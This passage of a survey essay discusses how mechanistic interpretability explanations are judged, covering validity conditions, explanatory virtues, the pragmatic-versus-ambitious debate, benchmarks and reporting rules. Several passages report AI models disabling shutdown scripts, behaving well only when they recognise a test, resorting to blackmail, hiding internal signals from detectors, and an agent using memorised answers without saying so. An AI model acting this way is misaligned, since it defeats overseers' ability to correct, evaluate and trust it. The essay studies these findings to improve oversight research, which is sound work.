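Ayonrinde and Jaburi also set four conditions that an explanation must meet to be valid in mechanistic interpretability. Most of the failing examples below come from their companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations*:

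| Condition | What it requires | An explanation that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Model-level | It concerns the network, not the software around it | "The chatbot got the date right because it searched the web" |
| Ontic | It refers to things that really exist in the model | "The aether pushed a bottle, which pushed the pen off the desk" |
| Causal-mechanistic | It gives a chain of causes without gaps | "The rod got longer because all metals expand when heated" |
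| Falsifiable | It makes predictions that could turn out wrong | "The seasons change when Zeus feels like it" |

Taken literally, the ban on gaps excludes Wang and colleagues' circuit, which leaves the MLPs unexplained, and Anthropic's attribution graphs, which take the attention weights as given. The companion paper, however, gives partial credit to methods that explain one part of a network, as long as the result could contribute to a full causal account.

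Restricting explanations to the model also limits what they can cover. A language model only produces probabilities for the next token, while a product built on it may sample from those probabilities, call other software and combine several models. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that understanding the network may not be enough to explain what such a system does.

### Mechanisms, beliefs and representations

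Kästner and Crook (2024) argue in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* that AI researchers should look for mechanisms as life scientists do. A biologist explains how the heart pumps blood by identifying its chambers and valves and showing how their arrangement makes blood flow one way. By this standard, a catalogue of a model's features, like a list of organs, becomes an explanation only when the researcher shows how the parts work together.

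David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional interpretability in artificial intelligence*, proposes explaining AI systems by what they believe and want. An explanation such as "The model believes that the Colosseum is in Rome and wants to answer correctly" is easy to follow and predicts the model's answers to many differently worded questions. It leaves out the steps that produce those answers, so on its own it would not satisfy Ayonrinde and Jaburi. But because two networks could hold the same belief through different mechanisms, a researcher can be right about the belief without having to choose between rival circuits.

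She still needs evidence that the model represents the fact at all. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. The activations must carry information about the fact, the model must use that information, and the activations must be capable of misrepresenting the fact. Smoke, for example, carries information about fire but can't misrepresent it. If copying an activation from the Louvre sentence makes a model place the Colosseum in Paris, the copied activation misrepresents where the Colosseum is, which is a reason to think it represents a location.

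*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) notes that mechanisms are one of several kinds of explanation theorists can aim for, and uses three open problems in the field to illustrate where philosophy could help. The dispute over the word "feature" makes this plausible. Experiments can establish what activates a neuron and what it affects, but researchers who agree on both may still disagree about whether the neuron has one meaning.

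### Explanatory virtues

Two valid explanations can still conflict, as they did for the networks that combine reorderings of objects. To help researchers choose, *Evaluating Explanations* collects properties that philosophers of science have taken as signs that a theory is true. It calls them explanatory virtues and draws them from four traditions:

- **Bayesian:** the explanation makes the observed data probable, makes precise predictions, and was plausible to begin with.
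- **Kuhnian**, after the historian of science Thomas Kuhn: it is consistent, simple and fruitful, meaning that it also predicts data the researcher didn't have when she proposed it.
- **Deutschian**, after the physicist David Deutsch: it is falsifiable and hard to vary, so that changing its details would spoil it.
- **Nomological:** it appeals to general laws.

The paper defines many of these mathematically. One Bayesian virtue, co-explanation, measures how well an explanation E connects separate observations:

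co-explanation = log₂ [P(all observations | E) / product of P(each observation | E)]

Suppose a researcher claims that one attention head serves two tasks, but she doesn't know whether the model has a backup for it. She expects that ablating the head will break both tasks or neither, with equal probability, so each task has a 1/2 chance of breaking. A rival account attributes the tasks to two unrelated circuits, with the same chance of breaking for each task. If both tasks break, that result had a probability of 1/2 under her account and 1/4 under the rival. The co-explanation of her account is log₂(0.5/0.25), or 1 bit, and the rival's is 0.

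Hard-to-vary explanations are those for which no small edit increases the following score:

score = log₂ P(observations | E) − complexity of E

Suppose an explanation has a complexity of 20 bits and gives the observations a probability of 1/8. Its score is −3 − 20 = −23. Adding an exception for one awkward prompt raises the probability to 1/2 but adds 5 bits of complexity, so the score falls to −1 − 25 = −26. If the exception added only 1 bit, the score would rise from −23 to −22, and the original explanation would not be hard to vary.

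This calculation depends on the measure of complexity, and different measures can rank explanations differently. Suppose one autoencoder describes an activation with four of its 1,024 features, and another uses three of about a million. Counting active features favours the larger autoencoder. But picking one feature out of 1,024 takes 10 bits and picking one out of a million takes about 20, so the smaller autoencoder needs 40 bits and the larger one about 60. Ayonrinde and Jaburi prefer to count bits, which they report discourages autoencoders from splitting features unnecessarily and gives researchers a principled way to choose the number of features.

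They use the virtues to assess four methods:

| Method | Main strengths | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering, which groups similar inputs or activations | Simplifies the model and makes testable predictions | Gives no causal account and may fail on unusual inputs |
| Sparse autoencoders | Balance accuracy with simplicity and reuse the same features across inputs | Include features that barely affect the output, so their values are almost arbitrary |
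| Circuits | Give testable causal accounts | Usually treat each task separately and appeal to no general laws |
| Compact proofs | Reward both accuracy and simplicity | Nobody knows how to get informative results for much larger models |

The ratings are the authors' own judgements on a three-grade rubric. Their complaint about the lack of general laws seems fair. They compare cataloguing a model's features to naming every beetle species in an ecosystem without learning how they evolved or interact.

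It is less clear that all the virtues are evidence of truth. Fruitfulness is strong evidence, because a false explanation will usually fail on new data sooner or later. Simplicity is weaker evidence, because training need not produce a network that people can describe briefly. For example, GPT-2's backup heads make a true account of the indirect object task longer than a false one that leaves them out.

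### An account that nobody can follow

According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, the complete record of a network's calculations on an input is also an explanation. It meets all four of their conditions for validity and is as accurate and precise as an explanation can be. They consider it a bad explanation because it compresses nothing, doesn't cover other inputs and contains no general principles. A dense model with 100 billion parameters performs roughly 200 billion operations per token, so reading the record for one token at one operation per second would take over 6,000 years.

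One could object that this record doesn't explain anything. If a passenger asks why her flight was late, the path of every air molecule around the aircraft doesn't answer her question, even if someone could in principle work out the answer from it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves describe a scientific explanation as an answer to a "why" question and say that people understand something when they grasp an accurate explanation of it. But if an account has to be understood to be an explanation at all, whether it counts depends on who reads it, and an explanation of a circuit would stop being one when shown to a child.

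It seems better to separate whether an account is correct from whether people understand it. An account can correctly describe a mechanism even if no one follows it, but it explains the mechanism to someone only if that person can follow it. The complete record describes the mechanism correctly, but people can't follow it. A heat map can make sense to people yet have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. Shortening an account doesn't guarantee understanding either. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a zip file is shorter than the original but not obviously easier to understand.

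A more worrying possibility is a short, well-organised account that uses concepts people can't grasp. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call these alien concepts, as distinct from unfamiliar ones that people could learn with effort or a good translation. Their "Principle of Explanatory Optimism" is the conjecture that people can understand everything important about how intelligent systems behave or, in a weaker version, most of it. They think interpretability can't succeed unless at least the weaker version is true, but they offer no argument for either version and leave key terms undefined.

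The conjecture would be hard to refute by experiment, because a concept can seem alien when nobody has found the right translation. Cammarata's "pr" neuron, for example, looked arbitrary until he decoded and translated the text that activated it. If such efforts failed repeatedly, that would be evidence for alien concepts, but it could also mean that researchers had the wrong units or tools.

### The pragmatic position

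Even a reader who could understand any explanation would have to decide how much detail she needed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that this depends on her purpose, because guaranteeing that a model is safe requires more precision than roughly steering it. Some researchers go further and judge an explanation by whether it serves the reader's purpose.

In December 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped pursuing complete reverse engineering. The team now chooses a goal that matters for the safety of future AI, then measures progress towards it with a "proxy task" on current models. If the goal is to detect hidden aims in future models, for example, researchers can train a model to have a secret aim and test whether colleagues who don't know the aim can find it. The team tries simple methods first, such as changing the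 prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and uses more complicated ones only if those fail.

The team's experience with sparse autoencoders was one reason for the change. It spent much of 2024 on them, largely trying to reconstruct activations more accurately with a given number of active features. In hindsight, the researchers could not say how much a smaller reconstruction error mattered, and they learned more from trying to use the features. They also came to suspect that networks combine some readable structure, which accounts for the main aspects of their behaviour, with a long tail of messy heuristics. If so, an explanation could be useful for many purposes without ever being complete.

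One of their examples doesn't involve the model's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems and would be shut down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, which looked like self-preservation. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which of two conflicting instructions took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown did, it always complied. This explanation is closer to the beliefs and wants that Chalmers discusses than to a circuit, but it led to a prediction that could have failed. It doesn't cover every model, since another group found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt.

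### The ambitious position

Four days later, Leo Gao, who co-developed OpenAI's sparse models, defended the original aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, speaking for himself rather than for OpenAI. He wants circuits that are necessary and sufficient for a behaviour, and he gives two reasons for pursuing them even when less demanding methods bring quicker results.

Different internal processes can produce the same behaviour, so a model that is scheming against its developers may act just like one that isn't. Gao compares testing behaviour to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which gives only a little information per experiment and can mislead. Understanding the mechanism is more like using a proper debugger, which can reveal several false assumptions at once.

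Gao's other reason is that he expects future AI to differ greatly from today's. Someone who knows why a fix to a program works can predict which changes will break it, while someone who just changed settings until the program worked cannot.

He also argues that researchers can measure progress in ambitious work by replacing activations with values predicted from descriptions, or by applying causal scrubbing to a circuit, and seeing how much performance the model loses. He concedes that every existing method scores "precisely zero" on the strongest versions of these tests. He takes this as a reason to work towards stricter tests and to value rigour more, because researchers have little incentive to publish a circuit that passes a harder test but looks no more impressive than earlier ones.

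Gao cites the small size of the circuits in his sparse models as evidence of progress. The heads in the indirect object circuit have 1,664 channels in all, whereas his circuits explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He acknowledges that the comparison favours the sparse models because his team trained them to be readable. He also notes that neurons and connections chosen at random from the sparse models are generally much harder to interpret than those in the published circuits.

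A commenter on Gao's post objected that full understanding is impossible because a model contains far more detail than a person can hold in mind. Looking up details as needed doesn't solve this, because to be sure of the answer to even one question, a researcher has to rule out that something elsewhere in the model, such as a backup head, changes it. The researcher could settle for a well-supported answer instead, but the commenter doubted that this would differ from the pragmatic approach. Another commenter, a mathematician, asked whether every small region of the data might have its own valid explanation without there being a single explanation for all of it. A person could then understand the model's behaviour on any given prompt without having an explanation of the whole model.

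Another commenter supported Gao, arguing that pragmatic methods are limited because developers who use a signal inside a model to detect and discourage bad behaviour also reward the model for hiding that signal. A deeper understanding might be harder for the model to evade, and would help developers correct the cause of the behaviour.

*The Endgame for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) attributes the dispute to the lack of an agreed goal. This is at least partly right, because Nanda's team and Gao are betting on different approaches and could agree on every experimental result yet still disagree about what to do next. But their practical positions are closer than the labels suggest. Nanda's team wants some researchers to continue reverse engineering, and it accepts successfully predicting an intervention's effect as a proxy task.

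### Steering and detection

Some of the evidence for the pragmatic side comes from tests of sparse autoencoders. Many researchers hoped that autoencoder features would be good for steering, which means changing a model's activations to push its output towards a concept. *AxBench* (2025) compared sparse autoencoders with other methods of steering and detecting concepts, and found that even simple methods outperformed the autoencoders.

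A later study suggests that the choice of features was part of the problem. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled examples to select and label features. Autoencoders then performed almost as well on the same benchmark as LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights. Features were also "surprisingly causal" of their labels when the researchers selected them using only the interpretability-based parts of their procedure. So the autoencoders contained better directions for steering than *AxBench* had suggested. But a researcher who needs labelled examples to find those directions already knows what she is looking for, and could use the examples to train a simpler method instead.

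Results for detection were also disappointing. Classifiers built from a few autoencoder features mostly did not handle unfamiliar data better than ordinary probes, though Nanda's team had expected them to because they would rely on meaningful concepts. The team mentions one partial exception, a study in which autoencoders seemed better for detecting personal information, though not when the data was only in English.

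The choice of dataset can hide such differences. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compares autoencoder features with other probes. On one dataset, all the scores are between 0.991 and 1, so that dataset barely separates the methods. On another, they range from 0.551 to 0.856. An average over many easy datasets would make the methods look more alike than they are on difficult ones.

None of this shows that autoencoder features are false, or that the methods that beat them are true. An essay in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of interpretability papers from Anthropic, describes a layer whose features together accurately predict whether a picture contains a dog's head. A probe will find a "dog detector" there, even if the layer is better understood as not having one yet. The probe may be the more useful detector and still give the wrong account of the layer. Successful steering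 doesn't show that an account is right either, since in Korznikov and colleagues' tests, partly random autoencoders made targeted changes to a model's output as well as fully trained ones did.

Autoencoders have been more useful when researchers didn't know what to look for. Nanda's team credits them with revealing that models represent whether they can recall facts about a person or thing. Steering a model with the features they found made it invent facts instead of saying it didn't know, or say it didn't know the answers to simple questions. A benchmark that supplies the concept in advance can't measure this kind of discovery.

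### True but useless, useful but false

A true explanation can still fail a practical test. It may be too long to use or concern a model nobody deploys, or an easier method may work better. For example, an account of how a small model closes quotation marks can be correct even if a developer can fix the punctuation by changing the prompt. An explanation may also become useful only later. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before they had invented them. The DeepMind team accepts that curiosity-driven research has produced important discoveries, but thinks too many researchers persist for too long without checking whether they have found anything.

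*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* raises the related objection that researchers who study a model's internals do extra work but must compete with simpler methods that don't require it. The projects that survive are those that beat the simpler methods, whether or not they produced any understanding.

Good results on a proxy task can also come from something other than the explanation. When researchers searched for a model's hidden aim, they had access to its training data, which included some obviously suspicious documents. Nanda's team notes that some solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search. Such a search might not work on a model that had developed a hidden aim by itself.

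The team's main example of useful interpretability shows how hard it can be to tell whether an explanation is right. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found that the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had fallen to 0%. The model had become good at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic built a direction for "this is a test" from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. Autoencoder features did no better than this direction.

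Anthropic's explanation is that suspicion had been hiding the misbehaviour. Nanda's team raises, but doubts, the possibility that the direction also contained something related to misbehaviour itself, so that subtracting the direction caused the misbehaviour. Lindsey's team found that several other directions stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it resort to blackmail, so removing the visible signs of suspicion was not enough to produce misbehaviour.

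The two explanations agree about the tests but not about conversations that the model takes to be real. Using 8% as a rough figure, they predict these rates of misbehaviour:

| Situation | Suspicion was hiding misbehaviour | Subtracting the direction causes misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Looks like a test, model unchanged | 0% | 0% |
| Looks like a test, direction subtracted | 8% | 8% |
| Looks real, model unchanged | 8% | 0% |
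| Looks real, direction subtracted | 8% | 8% |

Only the third row separates them, so Anthropic's published rates for the tests can't settle the question. The missing experiment is also the hardest to run, because it needs situations that the model believes are real. Nanda's team notes that the model can recognise text written by a language model, which rules out most easy ways of creating such situations.

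## What shared benchmarks and reporting rules have been proposed?

Researchers usually choose their own tasks, models and scores for testing mechanistic explanations, which makes results from different papers hard to compare. Barez and colleagues add that many papers present carefully selected examples, say little about failures and don't compare a new method with simple alternatives. Some researchers have responded by building benchmarks, which are fixed tasks and scores that anyone can use, and others have proposed rules for what a paper has to report.

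### Models with a known mechanism

Ideally, a benchmark would compare a method's answer with the model's actual mechanism, but nobody knows the full mechanism of an ordinary language model. Tracr, which David Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, compiles a known program into a transformer, so researchers know which component carries out each step. They can then run a circuit search and count the components it finds, misses and wrongly includes. They still have to choose an ablation first, because the correct circuit can depend on it, as Miller and colleagues found.

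Success on compiled models may not carry over to trained ones. A compiler adds little that the program doesn't need, whereas GPT-2 has backup heads, heads that lower the right answer's score, and neurons that serve several tasks. This may be why built-in circuits did better than discovered ones in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, though the researchers who found the discovered circuits may also have made mistakes. Compiled models can't show which explanation is right because they have so little of this extra structure.

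For InterpBench, released in 2024, Rohan Gupta and colleagues trained networks in the usual way, by gradually adjusting the weights. The goal was for each network to respond as a chosen algorithm would when someone swaps its internal values. They also penalised any effect from components outside the intended circuit. The resulting weights look more like those of an ordinary model, and researchers still know the mechanism. But the training target is a single tidy circuit, so InterpBench is a weak test of whether a method can handle redundancy.

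### MIB, RAVEL and SAEBench

Aaron Mueller and colleagues released MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, in 2025. It mostly uses ordinary language models, with up to eight billion parameters, and has four tasks, including indirect object identification and arithmetic. It has two tracks, one for methods that find circuits and one for methods that find variables.

In the circuit track, a method ranks a model's components or connections by importance. MIB turns the ranking into a series of circuits, from a tiny fraction of the model up to all of it, and measures the normalised faithfulness f of each. This avoids comparing one method's small circuit with another's large one. Two scores summarise the series:

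performance ratio = area under f across circuit sizes

model distance = area under |1 − f| across circuit sizes

Suppose a method's circuits score 0.6, 1.4 and 1 at three sizes. If we use simple averages instead of areas, the performance ratio is 1, as if every circuit matched the model. The distance is 0.27, because the first circuit scores below the model and the second scores above it. Researchers can use the performance ratio to look for components that help with the task, and the distance to look for circuits that reproduce what the model does. The track also includes an InterpBench model, which lets researchers compare the result with the true circuit.

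In the variable track, the researcher supplies an algorithm, and the method must find where the model's activations hold one of the algorithm's variables. The score is interchange intervention accuracy.

The best circuit methods either estimated the effect of every connection from gradients or learned which connections to keep. For locating variables, distributed alignment search (DAS) did best, and autoencoder features did no better than ordinary neurons. DAS has an advantage because it trains on the same kind of swap that the benchmark scores. Makelov and colleagues showed that it can also find directions that change the output through a route the model doesn't normally use, and the accuracy score doesn't detect this.

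Later in 2025, the BlackboxNLP workshop ran a competition based on MIB. Entrants raised the circuit scores by combining several search methods and by regularisation, and one team raised the variable scores partly with nonlinear maps. The gain in variable scores is hard to interpret, because Sutter and colleagues showed that a sufficiently flexible map can fit algorithms that the network doesn't use.

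RAVEL, a 2024 benchmark by Jing Huang and colleagues, tests whether a method can separate related facts about one thing. For example, an intervention on the feature for a city's country should make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French. The score measures both whether the intended fact changes and whether the other facts stay the same, whereas most measures of steering or patching consider only the intended change.

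In 2025, Adam Karvonen and colleagues released SAEBench, a benchmark for sparse autoencoders. According to Barez and colleagues, it combines reconstruction scores with practical tasks such as removing gender bias. Karvonen and colleagues found that better scores on the usual measures did not reliably lead to better results on the practical tasks.

### Agents that may already know the answer

Language models now do some interpretability research themselves, and a natural test is whether they can repeat published findings. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) ran this test on an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1. They gave it circuits that other researchers had found and asked what each component does. The agent could inspect attention weights, apply the logit lens, patch activations and write its own prompts. Claude then grouped components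 with similar roles.

The test covered six published analyses, from an eight-head circuit for acronyms in GPT-2 small to a 64-head circuit in LLaMA-7B for tracking which object is in which box. Another model, GPT-5, judged which published description each of the agent's descriptions matched. The agent did fairly well, but a simpler system that received a fixed set of experimental results and answered in one pass did about as well. The score was based only on final answers, so it did not reflect the agent's 6,382 tool calls or the sensible experiments it designed to challenge its own hypotheses.

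Some of the published answers were also questionable. Earlier researchers had labelled one head in Pythia-160M a "previous token" head, but Haklay and colleagues checked it on 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token got the most attention only 42% of the time. An agent that reported this accurately would have lost marks for contradicting the published label.

Claude already knew one of the answers. When Haklay and colleagues asked about the indirect object circuit without giving it any experimental results, it listed heads by layer and number, along with their roles. The list wasn't perfect, with five duplicate token heads instead of the published circuit's three. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of recalling the circuit. During the experiments, Claude never mentioned recognising the task and mostly avoided the original paper's terms, so someone reading its work would have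 had little reason to suspect that it knew the circuit.

To find out how much Claude relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues corrupted its evidence:

result shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

Accuracy hardly fell for α up to about 0.7 but dropped substantially above that. Memory alone can't explain the drop, because an agent that ignored the experiments would have done equally well with shuffled results. Moderate noise may have had little effect because Claude filled the gaps from memory or because it could still identify the pattern in the noisy results. A cleaner test would use unpublished circuits, which could come from newly trained models with known mechanisms.

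Haklay and colleagues propose a score that doesn't need a published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should make little difference to the model's output. They swap the weights that determine where the heads attend, then separately swap the weights that determine what they write. The distance between two heads is the average change in the output across the two swaps. A good grouping puts heads close to others in their own group and far from those in other groups. For each head, let a be its average distance to its own group and b its average distance to the nearest other group:

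silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

For the indirect object circuit, the average score was 0.21 for the published grouping, 0.03 for the agent's typical grouping and −0.28 for random ones. On four of five tasks, groupings with higher scores agreed more with the published ones. On the fifth, indirect object identification in Pythia-160M, there was almost no relationship between score and agreement. The score does not assess the descriptions, so an agent that grouped the name movers correctly but called them "punctuation heads" would score no lower.

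### Disclosing assumptions

Benchmarks compare methods, but most papers make a claim about a particular model, and readers need to know what that claim depends on. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) want researchers to state their identification assumptions, as economists must when they claim that a policy raised employment. These are the conditions under which the data would show that the causal claim is true. In activation patching, for example, a change in the output shows that the patched component belongs to the model's normal route only if the patch didn't activate a dormant route.

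Lin and Liu first audited ten papers on circuits, autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Five papers used a score such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without separating the score from the assumptions, and three partly separated the two. The remaining two papers, which did separate them, were both about how existing tests fail.

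Two people then coded 30 papers independently and again found no dedicated section. They counted 19 papers that substituted a score for an assumption, or 26 if they resolved their disagreements the other way. They often disagreed about whether a paper had partly disclosed its assumptions, with an agreement of 0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The larger audit is weak support for what Lin and Liu treat as their most secure finding, the absence of dedicated sections. Its coders saw only each paper's title, abstract, research area, venue and year, and abstracts rarely mention what sections a paper has. The ten-paper audit did include a search of the main text, but it had one coder and a hand-picked sample, so it can't show how common the problem is. Its coder may also have been too harsh in marking Wang and colleagues as having no test that could have gone against them. They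 used a greedy search to test whether the indirect object circuit left anything out, and they reported that it did.

The proposed rule has five parts:

1. State in the abstract whether the paper claims a cause or only an association.
2. If it claims a cause, name the strategy for identifying that cause.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, test it, show how the results would change if it were false, or say what finding would count against it.
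5. Discuss how the conclusions would change if key assumptions failed.

The rule applies only to causal claims, so researchers can avoid it by describing their results as associations. The rule doesn't commit them to a particular theory of causation. Lin and Liu recognise that assumption sections could become boilerplate, and want reviewers to distinguish real assumptions and tests from a perfunctory checklist.

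### Matching the claim to the evidence

Even with her assumptions listed, a researcher may describe her result too strongly. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, address this with a ladder of causal questions from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. *What's your Use Case?* had sorted interpretability claims by the same hierarchy in 2023. Joshi and colleagues' example is a model that refuses harmful requests:

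| Rung | Question | What a good result supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do some activations predict refusal? | Refusal can be decoded from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Intervening here changes refusal on the tested prompts | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or it will work on new jailbreaks |
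| Counterfactual | On this prompt, where the model complied, what change would have made it refuse? | This change would have caused refusal on this prompt | The same change works on other prompts |

Evidence from one rung doesn't support a claim on a higher one. By this standard, a sparse autoencoder's low reconstruction error supports only an associational claim, and so does a description that predicts when a feature is active. An ablation supports a claim about the effect of that ablation on the tested prompts.

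Joshi and colleagues want researchers to specify three further things: the exact quantity they want to measure, the interventions they allow, and the rival explanations that their evidence can't separate. They illustrate the last with two iron filings, only one of them magnetised, which a researcher could tell apart with a magnet but not by looking at them or weighing them. Similarly, a researcher can't tell whether a feature represents sentiment or topic if the two always change together in her data.

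They raise a similar objection to judging interpretability by proxy tasks, an approach used by Nanda's team at Google DeepMind. They argue that success on a proxy task supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out internal explanations that would work for the proxy but fail on the real goal.

In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence. They assigned common verbs to rungs, so a paper that used "encodes" to describe a patching result could count as making a counterfactual claim even if the researcher meant something weaker. The result is therefore better evidence of ambiguous language than of exaggeration, and they attribute it to the field's unsettled terminology rather than to unreliable findings.

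Joshi and colleagues also say that counterfactual claims remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. For a single prompt, this seems too pessimistic. A researcher can run the same prompt with and without an intervention, whereas a doctor can't observe how a treated patient would have fared without treatment. But comparing the two runs doesn't show what would happen on other prompts, or which other activations the researcher should have held fixed. Joshi and colleagues leave open when patching gives a true counterfactual.

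### Five dimensions

Barez and colleagues offer the most detailed set of measurements, covering five dimensions. Their formulas use the effect of a set of components S on an input x:

effect(S, x) = model's score on x − score on x with S replaced by reference values

The framework suggests several measures for each dimension. Here is one of each:

| Dimension | Question | Example measure |
|---|---|---|
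| Attribution faithfulness | Does the method estimate each component's effect correctly? | Average of \|estimated effect − measured effect\| |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the components account for? | Share of inputs where \|effect\| is at least τ |
| Stability | Does the result survive changes that shouldn't matter? | (highest result − lowest result) / average result, across settings |
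| Causal validity | Are the components necessary, sufficient and specific? | Necessity = 1 − average score with S replaced / average full score |
| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people? | Chance of predicting the model correctly with the explanation − chance without it |

"Completeness" has yet another meaning here, and the example measure has a weakness. If a model can't do a task at all without its first MLP, that MLP alone affects every input and gets a perfect coverage score, even though an explanation consisting only of it would leave out nearly everything. The framework's other completeness measures test how well a reconstruction preserves the model's activations or performance. They don't have this problem, but they apply only to methods that reconstruct activations.

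The necessity score also differs from necessity as Joshi and colleagues define it. They call a component necessary on a particular prompt if removing it would have changed the output, whereas Barez and colleagues average over prompts. Suppose a model has a logit difference of 2 on each of two prompts. Ablating component A changes these to 3 and −1, and ablating component B changes both to 1. The average is 1 in each case, so A and B both have a necessity score of 0.5. But ablating A makes the model answer the second prompt incorrectly, while ablating B changes neither answer.

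The protocol has five steps. The researcher defines the model, layers and behaviour, chooses baselines such as random directions or single neurons, and applies the method with different random seeds and settings. The last two steps are to measure all five dimensions and to report them all, including failures and unexplained behaviour. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing each ablation with an ablation of the same number of random components, and checking other behaviours to see whether the effect is specific.

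The paper presents the framework as a starting point and lists its limits. Other formulas may suit some cases better, thresholds such as τ may have no theoretical basis, and scores may depend on the task. Measuring everything takes substantial resources, especially the studies with human participants, and an explanation that is clear to an interpretability researcher may be unclear to a specialist in another field.

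The stability dimension matters more than its modest formula suggests. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports a pre-registered test in which 7,561 defensible analyses of the same model on the same task led to nine different claims about its circuit. The most common claim, with 41% of the analyses, was that the behaviour depends on many components in early layers. The second, with 28%, was that it depends on a few components in late layers. The chance that two randomly chosen analyses disagree is:

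1 − sum of (share of each claim)² = 0.73

The threshold set in advance was 0.20. Some of these disagreements concern only the number of components. But even if we compare only whether the claims are about early, middle or late layers, two analyses disagree about 57% of the time. Readers can't see this disagreement in a paper that reports only one analysis, however careful it is.

### Refutation, controls and prediction

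Some proposals set scientific standards without prescribing a full set of measurements. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) want claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A reproducible claim must hold across runs and on unfamiliar inputs, and a predictive one must predict failures that nobody has yet observed.

They imagine a translation model whose training data contains only male doctors and no other men. One neuron makes the model choose masculine words. It could represent "doctor", which would suggest bias, or simply "male". Both descriptions fit the training data perfectly, and only sentences about female doctors, or about men in other jobs, can separate them. Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods:

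| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models, which base their answers on concepts labelled by people | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention weights | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

No method gets three "yes" ratings. The ratings come from argument and a reading of the literature, not from a common experiment, and some are debatable. Joshi and colleagues cite evidence that probes fail on unfamiliar data and that probes trained on different datasets can find different directions. If reproducibility includes working on unfamiliar inputs, an unqualified "yes" for probes seems generous.

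Eftekharizadeh proposes a standard for the narrower claim that a model's explanation uses the information behind its answer. A sentence about an expert's choice strongly influenced the answers, but three of the four models mentioned this influence in at most 1.8% of their explanations, and the fourth in 6.4%. These omissions don't settle whether the explanations used that information, because a model may use information without mentioning it.

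Under the standard, each kind of positive result needs its own control:

- If a few components account for most of the effect, the researcher compares them with components that are generally just as important.
- If copying activations from the answering run changes the explanation, she checks whether activations carrying a different choice by the expert change it just as much.
- If a direction records the expert's choice, she compares it with a direction fitted to scrambled labels.

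She then reports the difference:

specificity = effect of the intervention − effect of the control

The researcher has to choose where to intervene before seeing which location gives the best result, and can analyse the final test data only once. These rules would be useful for much more than self-explanations, particularly for directions that a search has optimised to change the output.

In *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, Bugaud asks researchers to first derive a prediction from the proposed mechanism, register it before anyone generates the test data, and test it blind on models they haven't used. Registering the prediction prevents them from adjusting the mechanism to fit the result. They then intervene at several strengths, with controls, and test whether the claim holds on unfamiliar data.

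*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) calls for the community to develop guidelines through continuous collaborative reviewing. The paper includes a letter-grade scheme and a tool that uses a language model to check whether a written circuit explanation contains evidence for each item on a checklist. The tool could quickly expose missing controls, but it doesn't rerun the experiments, so a well-written account of a flawed experiment could pass. The language model may also have learned about the published circuit in training, as Claude and GPT-5 had.

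### Where the proposals disagree

The proposals overlap, but they ask researchers for different things:

| Proposal | Main requirement | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and Liu | State and examine the assumptions behind a causal claim | A paper can disclose its assumptions and still describe a poor circuit |
| Joshi and colleagues | Make no claim stronger than the type of evidence allows | A modest claim can rest on a badly run experiment |
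| Barez and colleagues | Measure and report five dimensions | Good scores can hide a failed assumption |
| Lee and colleagues | Make claims falsifiable, reproducible and predictive | Researchers can disagree about whether a method qualifies |
| Eftekharizadeh | Compare each positive result with a control specific to the variable | The control may differ from the intervention in some other way |
| Bugaud | Register a prediction, then test it on new models and data | Another mechanism may make the same prediction |

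Two of these proposals can treat the same evidence differently, as the indirect object circuit shows. Lin and Liu, who use the circuit as an example, would have Wang and colleagues state three assumptions: the circuit includes every route by which the model finds the indirect object, patching activates no parallel route, and the logit difference captures the behaviour.

| Result from 2022 | Under the five dimensions | Under the disclosure rule |
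|---|---|---|
| The circuit recovers 87% of the model's score | A sufficiency score of 0.87, in the circuit's favour | Leaves the first assumption untested |
| Ablating the three name movers lowers the score by 5% | A necessity score of 0.05, against the name movers | Shows that other heads can take over, so the circuit has to include them |
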